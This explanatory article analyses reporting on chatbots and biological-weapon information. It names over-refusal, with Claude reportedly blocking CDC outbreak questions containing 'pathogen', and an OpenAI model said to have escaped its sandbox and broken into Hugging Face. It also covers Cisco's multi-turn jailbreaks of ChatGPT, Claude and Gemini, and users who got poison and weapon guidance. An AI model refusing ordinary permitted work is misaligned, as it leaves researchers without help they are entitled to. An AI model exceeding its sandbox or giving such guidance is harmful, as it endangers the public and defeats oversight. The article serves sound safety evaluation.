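# Reactions to Cisco's July 2026 findings on chatbots and bioweapon information

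## What was reported in July 2026

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation headlined "AI Chatbots Know How to Make Deadly Biological Weapons. Some Will Teach You." It dealt mainly with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three companies try to stop their chatbots from helping people make weapons or poisons. The Journal reported that these protections sometimes fail, citing two separate bodies of evidence.

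Researchers at Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment that also sells security products, tested the protections on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and got past them within five exchanges. A second report covered real use of ChatGPT. From the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked it about poisons and biological weapons, and some got detailed instructions.

Cisco's result and the users' conversations appeared in the same article, and both involve chatbots answering questions they should have refused, but they support different conclusions. Cisco's researchers were trying to make the protections fail, so their result is evidence about what a determined person can do, not about how often the protections fail in ordinary use. The users' conversations come from ordinary use, but only of ChatGPT, and most of them were about poisons.

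Much of the Journal's investigation relies on anonymous sources. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), an article for the technology site Gizmodo, lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

### How a chatbot's safeguards work

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write replies from an enormous body of text. That text includes a good deal of biology. Some of what a model picks up from it is useful to someone developing a vaccine and also, potentially, to someone who wants to hurt people, and a developer can't easily remove the dangerous part and keep the rest. So developers leave much of the knowledge in and surround it with safeguards, meaning everything they use to stop harmful answers. These come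 in layers:

- **Trained refusals.** The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should turn down, so that the model itself declines.
- **Filters.** Separate programs check the user's message before the model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it, and block what looks dangerous.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems, and sometimes staff, look through conversations for signs of misuse.
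- **Account bans.** The developer shuts out users whose conversations break its rules.

With several safeguards, a request that gets past one may still be caught by another. Refusals and filters can keep a dangerous answer from reaching the user. Monitoring often catches the conversation only afterwards, and a ban prevents further questions but doesn't undo answers the user has already received.

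A developer can make any of these layers stricter, but the model may then refuse legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones, which is called over-refusal. *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), from the Norwegian technology news site Digi.no, describes how the CDC, the US public health agency, had trouble using Claude while tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Claude refused questions that contained the word "pathogen", which ruled out most of the questions useful to an agency that works on pathogens.

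OpenAI faced the same pressure. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Some of the failures described below may be defects, while others may result from the company's decision to let scientists get their work done. The coverage doesn't show which are which.

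### The Cisco test

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, so five turns is a short conversation in which the user types at most five messages. A multi-turn attack tries to get a forbidden answer over several turns instead of in one request. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that in the July test, the Cisco team gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions until the chatbots gave out information about biological weapons.

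A multi-turn attack can work where a blunt request fails, partly because a safeguard that judges each message by itself can miss a danger that shows only in the conversation as a whole. The attacker can also adapt to what the model has just said. Conley and Chang (2026) describe this as the distinguishing feature of multi-turn testing when they set out Cisco's definitions in *Proprietary Problems*.

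Amy Chang, who worked on that paper, is Cisco's head of AI threat and security research and also commented on the July test. According to The Next Web, she believes no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The three chatbots in the July test are weak evidence for a claim about every model, but Chang had also co-written *Proprietary Problems*, a broader Cisco report from May 2026 in which none of 15 models withstood every multi-turn attack.

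Some of Chang's point is just arithmetic. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that end in an answer the tester counts as a failure of the safeguards. Suppose the rate for some model is 5%, and suppose each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which comes to about 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has turned down a request once may well turn down the next twenty versions of it, and someone who keeps trying also gives the monitoring more chances to notice. Still, a low rate is a long way from zero for a person with a free afternoon. Since no developer gets the rate to zero, the practical issue is how much persistence an attack takes, and whether the developer spots the attacker first.

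The five-turn result doesn't settle that, because it isn't a rate. The coverage of the test gives no number of attempts. If Cisco had held two hundred conversations with each chatbot and got through once, it would be true that the researchers bypassed the safeguards within five turns. It would be equally true if every conversation had got through. (The range of 8% to 88% that The Next Web printed alongside the test belongs to the May report, which measured something else.)

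It is also unclear which versions of the chatbots Cisco tested. Each of the three companies offers several models at once and replaces them often, so a result for "ChatGPT" could concern the newest model or one about to be retired. Nor is it clear whether the researchers used the ordinary apps, with every layer in place, or connected to the models directly, where there may be fewer layers. In the May report, Conley and Chang said explicitly that they had tested the models without the filters of a finished product. If the July test worked the same way, it got past the trained refusals but shows little about the other layers. If the team used the ordinary apps, the result is much more worrying.

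It is unclear from the coverage whether Cisco consulted a biologist in deciding which answers counted as failures. "Information about biological weapons" can range from the history of a state weapons programme to instructions that would work, and it takes a biologist to tell a usable answer from one that merely sounds expert.

No Cisco publication on the biological test has been found, so readers cannot check the reported details against the researchers' own write-up. The public knows about the test only from the Journal and the outlets that repeated its story.

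That is a reason for caution about the details, but less so about the basic result, which fits with what OpenAI had already found. The Next Web reports that by 2024, the company's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. Cisco showed that outsiders could do something similar in 2026 with three companies' products, in very few turns. It is impossible to tell whether that is better or worse than in 2024 without knowing how both sets of tests were run.

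### The people who asked ChatGPT

The second strand begins with OpenAI's release of the model GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. 이 (2026) retold the Journal's findings for the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*. In that account, hundreds of questions about biological weapons and toxic substances followed the release, from around the world. Other outlets wrote of hundreds of users, which is not quite the same, since one person can ask many questions. Those outlets also differ on the period. Pearl places the users in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reports that they have been asking since then.

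OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, which substantially qualifies a headline about biological weapons. A poison harms the people exposed to it, whereas biosecurity specialists most fear an organism that spreads from person to person. The line between poisons and biological weapons is blurry, since the international treaty banning biological weapons also covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The coverage does not explain where OpenAI drew that line.

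Two groups assessed how bad the answers were, and retellings tend to merge their views. OpenAI employees thought some answers were detailed enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. Biology and terrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words, which Pearl quotes. The Journal attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", so the experts' verdict reached the public second-hand, without their names or any account of what they were checking for.

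The word "some" appears in both judgments, which means that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got an answer of that kind. The number who did is undisclosed and could be anywhere from a handful to most of them.

People outside OpenAI also know little about what the users wanted. They may have been planning a crime or testing what ChatGPT would allow, and one report describes their intent as unconfirmed. Digi.no reports that one user got thorough instructions for a poison and then spoke of wanting to kill their parents. A reader can't tell whether this was a threat or a provocation, and the coverage does not link any of the conversations to a poisoning or attack.

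Pearl notes that the Journal never fully explains how these questions were detected, though it strongly implies that they came from real use and not from a safety exercise. If OpenAI's monitoring detected them, the count of "hundreds" leaves out anyone whose questions the monitoring missed.

OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police. US law did not require it to, and the company says it refers cases to law enforcement when it sees a credible danger in the real world. Of the layers described above, the refusals and filters failed in these conversations, and a later layer worked after the user already had the answer.

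This should not have been a complete surprise inside OpenAI. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the company reportedly did not think it was much good at this kind of biology. In 2025, after the 2024 tests, employees predicted that the models could become capable of giving meaningful help to someone with limited training in biology.

That prediction is close to OpenAI's reason for giving GPT-5 a high risk rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating dangerous capabilities, a "High" rating requires extra safeguards. The Decoder, following the Journal, reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release and that OpenAI nevertheless lowered GPT-5's rating that fall. The Next Web lists GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 models as rated "High" and mentions no change. Both reports can be right if The Next Web was giving GPT-5's rating at release. If OpenAI did lower the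 rating, it did so within months of the conversations that the experts found so accurate.

### Accuracy and uplift

Biosecurity researchers want to know about uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to cause harm with a tool than without it. If a chatbot repeats something that anyone could find in a library, the uplift may be close to zero, even if the answer is accurate and clearly breaks the developer's rules. The Decoder treats it as an open question whether chatbots create a new risk by delivering fast, tailored knowledge or simply make existing information easier to find.

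How useful a chatbot's answers are for making a biological weapon depends a lot on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, which summarizes a New York Times article, cites scientists who cautioned that chatbots alone don't make such weapons easy to produce, because creating a viable virus takes specialized knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. Their argument is about viruses, but most of the questions put to ChatGPT were about poisons, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to those questions.

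Chatbots may also be blurring the distinction. Anthropic, explaining why it studies biological risk, argues that a sufficiently advanced model differs from a website because it can act as an assistant. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a web page can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A good enough model might sort through the information and help that person, and might pass on some of the knowledge that used to be tacit. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, has a similar worry. According to 이, he thinks AI could help a lone person with some knowledge of biology plan an attack, and could help a terrorist group that already has trained people and resources learn from its failures.

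An expert can check the facts in a transcript, but only an experiment with people can show whether a high-school student could act on them and would do better than a student with a search engine. The coverage of the Journal's investigation describes no such experiment, either by Cisco or by the experts who read the ChatGPT conversations.

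## What Cisco had measured in May 2026

The July test was published without a success rate, so some outlets used figures from *Proprietary Problems*, a much larger study on a much broader subject that Conley and Chang had published on 27 May 2026. They wanted to know whether the usual test of a model, with one hostile message and one reply, predicts how well the model resists an attacker who can keep sending messages.

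Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Developers of closed models sell access to the models but keep the underlying files private. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single messages, or 30,090 in all, and then ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model.

Conley and Chang group these attacks into 1,456 "conversations" of about 4.8 attacks each. The term is confusing because a multi-turn attack is itself a conversation. A "conversation" here most likely means one harmful goal for one model, which the attacker pursued in about five different ways. That would be roughly 97 goals per model.

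The table gives attack success rates for some of the models. Conley and Chang count Grok with reasoning and Grok without it as two models. Reasoning is a setting that makes a model work through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% |
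| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% |

Cybersecurity Dive rounded the range to 8% to 88% in May. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate and Grok with reasoning off had the highest. Neither is a version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Among models from the three companies in the July test, multi-turn rates ran from 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

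Small differences between models may be due to chance. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 52 successes in 466 attacks, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points either way. The rates for GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.97%) fall within that margin. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

### One turn against several

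Conley and Chang put the most emphasis on their finding that a model's single-turn rate is a poor predictor of its multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was nine times its single-turn rate. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and Conley and Chang suggest that anyone deploying a model with such a large gap should review it by hand first.

In three of those eight cases, all Amazon models, the multi-turn rate was lower. This is odd because a good attacker with several turns can always open with the message that would have worked in a single turn, and so should succeed at least as often. The result is probably because the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco sorted the single messages and the multi-turn attacks under different lists of topics, and many of the single messages already used a known trick.

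Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

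By that standard, Cisco's comparisons between models are more reliable than its comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn tests, because every model faced the same testing system. GPT-5.4's ninefold rise can't be attributed to the extra turns alone, but it remains true that a low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn rate.

The study's cleanest comparison is between Grok with reasoning on and off, since only that setting changed. Its multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning on. Results for any chatbot may therefore depend heavily on settings that its users never see.

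### What counted as a success

The tests covered many kinds of harmful or unwanted content, and a successful attack could be fairly trivial. Getting a chatbot to swear counted towards the same total as getting it to help with a crime. Among single-message attacks, success rates were highest for hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialized advice (23.18%).

The multi-turn rates varied even more by topic. Among topics with at least 50 attacks across the 15 models, the rate ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. It was 50.67% for forest exploitation and 48.00% for branded content. A model's overall rate is an average across all topics, so it is a poor guide to how the model handles any one danger.

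When choosing prompts, Cisco's researchers also balanced a broad range of topics against high success rates, and they deliberately used challenging prompts for sensitive subjects such as violence. Conley and Chang warn that the results describe this set of prompts and are not an estimate of how often such failures happen in the real world.

Conley and Chang used the verdicts already recorded in Cisco's test data to determine which attacks had succeeded, and did not judge the answers again. They do not say how many of those verdicts came from people and how many from software. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier study of eight models whose files anyone can download, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) found success rates of 25.86% to 92.78% for multi-turn attacks. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo both ran those attacks and scored them, and the researchers cautioned that this kind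 of scoring can count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small models and scored the replies in three ways. One kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed merely restated the request.

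There is no sign that Cisco scored answers with anything as crude as a list of phrases. But a success in its data means that the scorer rated the answer as giving the attacker what they wanted, not that an expert found the answer would work.

### Whether the tests covered biological weapons

The text of *Proprietary Problems* gives no result for biological weapons, though they may have been among the topics. Cisco also runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they resist attack. Its list of 96 multi-turn categories includes "bio_weapon" but gives no results. Since 96 is very close to the number of goals per model in the May study, Cisco probably used much the same list there.

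If it did, each model faced only about five attacks on the subject. Conley and Chang warn against drawing conclusions about individual models from so few. Even if such attacks had a 45% chance of succeeding against a model, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that all five failed. Pooling the models would give around 75 attacks, enough for a rough average, but the text doesn't include one for this topic.

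The single messages are even less help, because none of the 21 content types the leaderboard lists for them is specific to biological weapons. Cisco's system for classifying AI risks does include a type for weapons and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025).

So the May figures can't show how easily someone could get biological-weapons information from any of the 15 models. A narrower test can come much closer to showing this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported one in July that covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It found that the cost of breaking four newer models varied more than a hundredfold.

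### Models without the rest of the product

Cisco reached the models through the developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, so its rates don't reflect the filters of a finished app. But some cloud companies apply built-in filters that a tester can't switch off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley noted when they launched the leaderboard. A low rate on the leaderboard may therefore be partly due to the company's filter. The same could be true of the May results, which would make it harder to compare models that Cisco reached through different providers.

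The May study has no data on how much a full set of safeguards would lower these rates. If a filter caught nine out of ten of the answers that an attacker got from Claude Opus 4.5, the rate would fall from 11.16% to about 1.1%. If the filter missed the same disguised requests that had got past the model, the rate might hardly change. Chang took a plausible middle position in an interview quoted in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*: "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it."

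The results also go out of date quickly. Cisco has since added Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to its leaderboard, which were not in the May study.

### What repeated attempts add

At Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate of 11.16%, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives a chance of about $1 - (1 - 0.1116)^{10} \approx 69\%$ of at least one success in ten. Each attempt is a whole conversation, so at five turns each, ten attempts would take fifty messages. That would be tedious, but a motivated person could easily do it.

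Besides independence, the calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. But the 11.16% is an average over many harmful goals, and a real attacker usually has only one. Suppose attempts never succeeded for half of the goals and succeeded 22.32% of the time for the other half. The average would still be 11.16%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be about 92% for the second half and zero for the first, or 46% overall. In the most extreme case, attempts always succeed for 11.16% of the goals and never for the rest, so trying again doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

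If the chance of success for each goal stays fixed, differences between goals can only lower the overall figure below 69%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore separates repeated attempts at one harmful request from attempts that each use a new one. A particular attacker's chance may well be higher than 69%, though, either because their goal is one the model defends against poorly or because they learn from each refusal.

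There is some direct evidence that a refusal isn't final. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model from Meta. Their language-model judge counted no successes when they sent each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when they collected 100 replies to each. The model's replies vary a little at random, so repeated tries can produce a success where a single try doesn't. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a current model behind several safeguards could behave very differently.

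Cisco's rates don't account for monitoring and bans, which can stop an attacker from trying repeatedly. Suppose a developer had a one-in-five chance of banning the attacker after each failed attempt. With the same 11.16% chance of success per attempt, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts would drop from 69% to about 37%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that a banned attacker can't open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a similar idea in a risk simulation, in which the chance of success depends on how long someone's attempt lasts.

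### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and places protective filters around them. Conley's job title is AI Defense Researcher. In its blog post about the May results, Cisco argued that if no model is safe by itself against repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as filters and monitoring. The post names AI Defense as a product that the findings are meant to inform, a connection SiliconANGLE (2026) also noted. Cisco makes the same point about long conversations when promoting the product's filters.

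Cisco also has ties to the developers. *Shields up*, its guide to defending against AI-enabled attacks, describes work with Anthropic on the Mythos Preview model and access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Cisco has a commercial reason to find models insecure, and perhaps also a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic and OpenAI.

This matters because Cisco made most of the choices that affect the rates, including the prompts and the definition of success. It is more a reason to want someone else to repeat the work than a reason to think the figures are wrong. Conley and Chang were fairly open about the limits of their data, and one of their most striking results does little to help sales, because switching on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate without any outside product.

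The recommendation has less support than the figures. Conley and Chang didn't rerun the attacks with AI Defense or any other filter in place, so their data can't show how much protection a customer would get by buying one.

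## How the press reported the finding

The Journal published its investigation on a Saturday, and most other outlets' reports appeared the following Monday, 27 July. Few covered both Cisco's findings and the people who had asked ChatGPT for dangerous information. Most wrote only about those people and left Cisco out. The Next Web covered both and added a figure from Cisco's May study, which was not part of the Journal's story.

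### The 88% in the headline

The Next Web reported in its headline that no AI model was "fully resistant to bioweapon queries" and added, "Attack success rates hit 88%." The 88% is the overall multi-turn rate that Conley and Chang reported in May for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and Grok was not among the three chatbots in the biological test. Most readers would take the headline to mean that 88% of attempts to get information about biological weapons from at least one chatbot had succeeded, which no published Cisco figure supports.

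The Next Web's article combines the two studies in its first paragraph. It describes the five-turn test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, followed by Chang's view that no model can hold out against a persistent enough user. It then reports a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models, which it attributes to "the team" without mentioning that this is a second study. The article credits the Journal for the test but gives no source for the range, so it is unclear whether The Next Web's own reporter combined the studies or the Journal had already done so.

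The first half of the headline is also exaggerated, since it presents Chang's view about models in general as a finding about biological weapons.

Reporters had handled the same figure more carefully in May. Cybersecurity Dive named the Grok model next to its 88% and quoted Conley and Chang describing their conclusion as "a claim about the current state of the closed-model frontier". SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gave the range as 7.9% to 88.3%. Both articles presented the results as a finding about security in general. The figure was first connected with biological weapons two months later, without any new data.

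The story would not have been reassuring even without Grok, because Gemini 3 Pro's rate in May was 73%. That figure would also have been the wrong one for biological weapons.

The Next Web also cited a third event, in which an OpenAI model had recently escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article presented this as proof that models can override their constraints "in both cyber and biological domains", but it described nothing biological about the break-in. The failures also differed, since the OpenAI model went past its limits while pursuing a task, whereas people talked the models in Cisco's test into answering.

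### Whether the trade-off is "structural, not solvable"

On over-refusal, The Next Web called the balance between safety and usefulness "structural, not solvable". It argued that a model that refuses biological questions cripples legitimate research, while one that helps scientists also helps everyone else.

Some of that is right. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can type the same question, and a filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart. For those questions, the developer has to choose between the risk of refusing the researcher and the risk of helping the attacker.

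Many questions aren't like that, though, and a more accurate filter can stop more of the dangerous ones while blocking fewer legitimate ones. As a made-up example, suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 biology questions, 100 of which are dangerous. One filter stops 90 of the dangerous questions but also blocks 5% of the legitimate ones, or 4,995. Making that filter stricter might stop 95 dangerous questions but block 9,990 legitimate ones, which is the trade-off in the article. A more accurate filter might stop the same 95 and block only 1% of the legitimate questions, or 999.

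The Next Web presents the CDC's trouble with Claude as the opposite failure, and it seems to call for a better filter. If Digi.no is right that Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen", the safeguard was very crude, and a more precise one could probably have let many of the agency's questions through at little extra risk. A developer can also check who is asking and give known laboratories fewer restrictions.

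"Structural" is fair, since no developer will get both errors to zero. "Not solvable" is misleading if readers take it to mean that further work on safeguards is pointless. The article ends by measuring the gap between how models should behave and how they do in "sentences, not engineering cycles". But five turns is the length of a successful conversation, which doesn't indicate how long the flaw would take to fix.

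### "Easy" and "recipes"

Vivek (2026) covered the test for the technology site Digital Trends in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. The full headline describes the chatbots as "coughing up bioweapon recipes". The article's description is calmer: "persistent conversations could push major AI chatbots past their biological safety barriers".

"Easy" and "persistent" imply different amounts of effort. Readers can't tell which word fits better without knowing the number of attempts. What is easy for people who attack models for a living may also be hard for anyone else.

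The word "recipes" is also stronger than the wording in the other accounts of the test. A recipe is a full set of instructions, while The Next Web wrote only that Cisco had obtained "information about biological weapons", which could be much less. "Recipes" fits the ChatGPT conversations better, though most of those concerned poisons. "Experts" may also mislead, since it suggests biologists in a headline about biological weapons, but Cisco's team specializes in computer security.

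Other headlines also used the word "recipes". The Decoder used it more accurately, saying in its headline that hundreds of people asked for recipes and only some of them got guides. Digi.no's headline translates as "AI chatbots are tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons", but the article covers ChatGPT's users and never mentions Cisco.

### Doubts about the danger

Pearl was the most sceptical of the technology reporters. Pearl's Gizmodo article had a subheading saying that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. Pearl argues that chatbots have so far mostly given bad actors general advice and encouragement, not much new ability. As an example, Pearl cites a New York Times report that members of the militant group Boko Haram asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl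 thinks a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped them too.

This is a fairly accurate description of what has happened so far, since none of the coverage ties a ChatGPT conversation to a biological attack. It is a weaker guide to what could happen, because the known cases leave out anyone who got useful help and hasn't yet acted on it. Good books on riding motorcycles are easy to find, but good books on the subjects that worry biosecurity specialists may not be. Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but the company running it can also report or ban users.

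Pearl worried more about copies of the models. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its files and run it on their own machine. Other companies can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and release it with open weights. People have also found ways to remove a model's trained refusals. Pearl guessed that uncensored versions of today's most alarming models might be for sale in two years to people who know where to look. According to the article, defences against this kind of tampering are also improving.

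If that happens, a test like Cisco's will matter less. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer running the model. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, its trained refusals may be the only safeguard left, and a person who can remove those doesn't need to persuade the model over five turns. In South Korea, 이 also listed cheap open-source models with easily removed safety features among the dangers.

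The Decoder did not mention Cisco either, and called it an open question whether chatbots add a new risk at all. Its short article is mostly about how OpenAI runs its business, including the lowered risk rating and repeated criticism that the company puts commercial interests ahead of security. It also mentions a recent study that found terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and get around the safeguards when they need to. This shows that the groups want help from chatbots, but not how much they gain from it. The motorcycle case suggests that some of the help they want is quite ordinary.

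### Coverage abroad

Russian headlines exaggerated the story. Lenta.ru published *Нейросеть научила пользователей изготавливать оружие массового поражения* (2026; "A neural network taught users to make weapons of mass destruction") shortly after four in the morning on 27 July. Life.ru's *WSJ* (2026) followed about four hours later with nearly the same headline. Both sites misspelled ChatGPT as "GhatGPT", so one probably copied the other or both drew on the same source. Together they provide little more evidence than one report would. Life.ru also wrote that the answers had come to light during a "check" of queries, which makes real users sound like testers.

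*ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ* (Захарова, 2026), a report for Vesti, a Russian broadcaster's site, left out OpenAI's statement that most of the questions concerned poisons, as Lenta.ru's version had. Both reports also dated the questions to February 2026, while other outlets said they began in the summer of 2025. The Journal may have dated particular conversations to February, but a reader who thinks the questions began then will miss their connection with the release of GPT-5.

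Zakharova also wrote that the events had not alarmed law enforcement. The Journal had reported that OpenAI didn't tell the police. This looks like a mistranslation of the English verb "alert", but it presents the company's decision as a failure by the police.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT довгий час давав рекомендації щодо створення зброї масового знищення* (2026), a Ukrainian report that credits another site, noworries.news, makes a different mistake. It says the Journal itself brought in the experts who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. The Journal attributed the experts' verdict to people familiar with the matter, which it would probably not have needed to do if the experts had been its own.

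One article ran under a headline stating that anyone with high-school knowledge can follow ChatGPT's instructions, but its text kept the caveats about who got such answers and what the users intended. Digi.no took its report of 3 August from the Danish magazine Ingeniøren. It widened the claim slightly, to hundreds of users asking "AI models such as ChatGPT", although the Journal counted only ChatGPT users.

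In Singapore, CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reported Cisco's finding without naming Cisco. It says that researchers got past the filters of major chatbots in about five turns, and it correctly presents this as separate from the conversations of ChatGPT's users. It is less careful in describing those conversations, saying that hundreds of users asked about biological weapons and that the chatbot "had provided detailed, workable answers". This omits the Journal's "some" and calls the answers workable, although no outlet has reported that anyone tested them.

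The clearest exception abroad was a Chinese article, 金融界's *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (2026), which kept the two Cisco studies apart where The Next Web did not. Published on a financial news site, it leads with Cisco and mentions the three chatbots and the five turns in its headline. It then covers ChatGPT's users separately, and it never mentions the 88% figure. According to a note at the end, an AI system wrote the article from other parties' data. Its sources are hard to trace because it credits the technology site CNMO and unnamed foreign media, never names the Journal, and presents what the Journal learned about ChatGPT's users as "public information".

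### The experts' verdict, retold

Pearl quotes the Journal as saying that experts reviewed the exchanges and "judged some as deadly accurate". The Next Web put "dangerously accurate" in quotation marks in the summary under its headline. Unless the Journal used both phrases, The Next Web presented a paraphrase as a quotation. The change in meaning is small. "Deadly accurate" can simply mean "extremely accurate", as when describing a marksman, and "dangerously" removes that ambiguity.

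A more important difference is how the two articles used the word "some." The Journal wrote that the experts found some of what they read accurate. The Next Web wrote, in the body of its article, that they examined "some conversations" and judged the information in them accurate, which means they found everything they read accurate.

*AI WARNING* (2026), published by the American community news site The Yeshiva World, gives the mildest version of the finding. It also describes "researchers and users" testing the models, without distinguishing what each group did. The table compares the versions, with the foreign ones in translation.

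| Outlet or reporter | The experts' verdict |
|---|---|
| The Journal, quoted by Pearl | Some exchanges "deadly accurate" |
| The Next Web | "Dangerously accurate" |
| CybersecAsia | Some "deadly accurate" and potentially usable for mass-casualty attacks |
| 이 | Some precise enough to help cause real casualties |
| Lenta.ru | The answers "deadly accurate" |
| InternetUA | Some "deadly accurate", meaning detailed enough for real harmful use |
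| 金融界 | Some fairly accurate and fairly dangerous |
| The Yeshiva World | Some information "concerning" |

CybersecAsia and one other source add that the answers could help someone kill people, so the Journal may have made that point elsewhere in its article. But these reports all repeat one verdict, so the number of them doesn't make it better established.

### The OECD's entry

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on the Journal's story, dated 26 July, is titled *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for its classification, and neither mentions Cisco.

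The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has directly or indirectly led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The system classified this event as an incident. Its explanation describes answers that users could "potentially" act on, but the next sentence treats the event as a cause of harm. The entry also lists death and injury among the types of harm, but none of the coverage reports that anyone died or was hurt because of these conversations, so "hazard" fits the published facts better.

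Another reason given is a violation of international law on weapons of mass destruction. That is doubtful, because the treaty banning biological weapons binds governments, and a chatbot's answer to a user isn't obviously a breach of it.

The monitor already had an entry from April with a very similar title, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). It describes how experts hired by AI companies documented dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who read only the titles could easily mistake the two for the same event, or treat hired experts and ordinary users as the same kind of evidence. Both entries carry a notice that people should not report their contents as the official views of the OECD, so nothing in them, including the label "incident", is an OECD finding.

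## What the developers said about their safeguards

OpenAI replied to the Journal about the people who had asked ChatGPT for dangerous information. No statement by Anthropic or Google about Cisco's test has been found, and the OpenAI replies that other outlets repeated don't address it either. The Journal may have printed a response to the test that other outlets didn't repeat.

Pearl relays most of what OpenAI said. The company said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates their safety before release. It also said it can "identify and disrupt attempts" to get harmful biological information from them, though Pearl thinks this wording is the Journal's paraphrase of a spokesperson.

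The developers' statements are compatible with what the Journal reported. A model can still answer a question that its developer trained it to refuse, and banning a user counts as disruption even if they already have the instructions.

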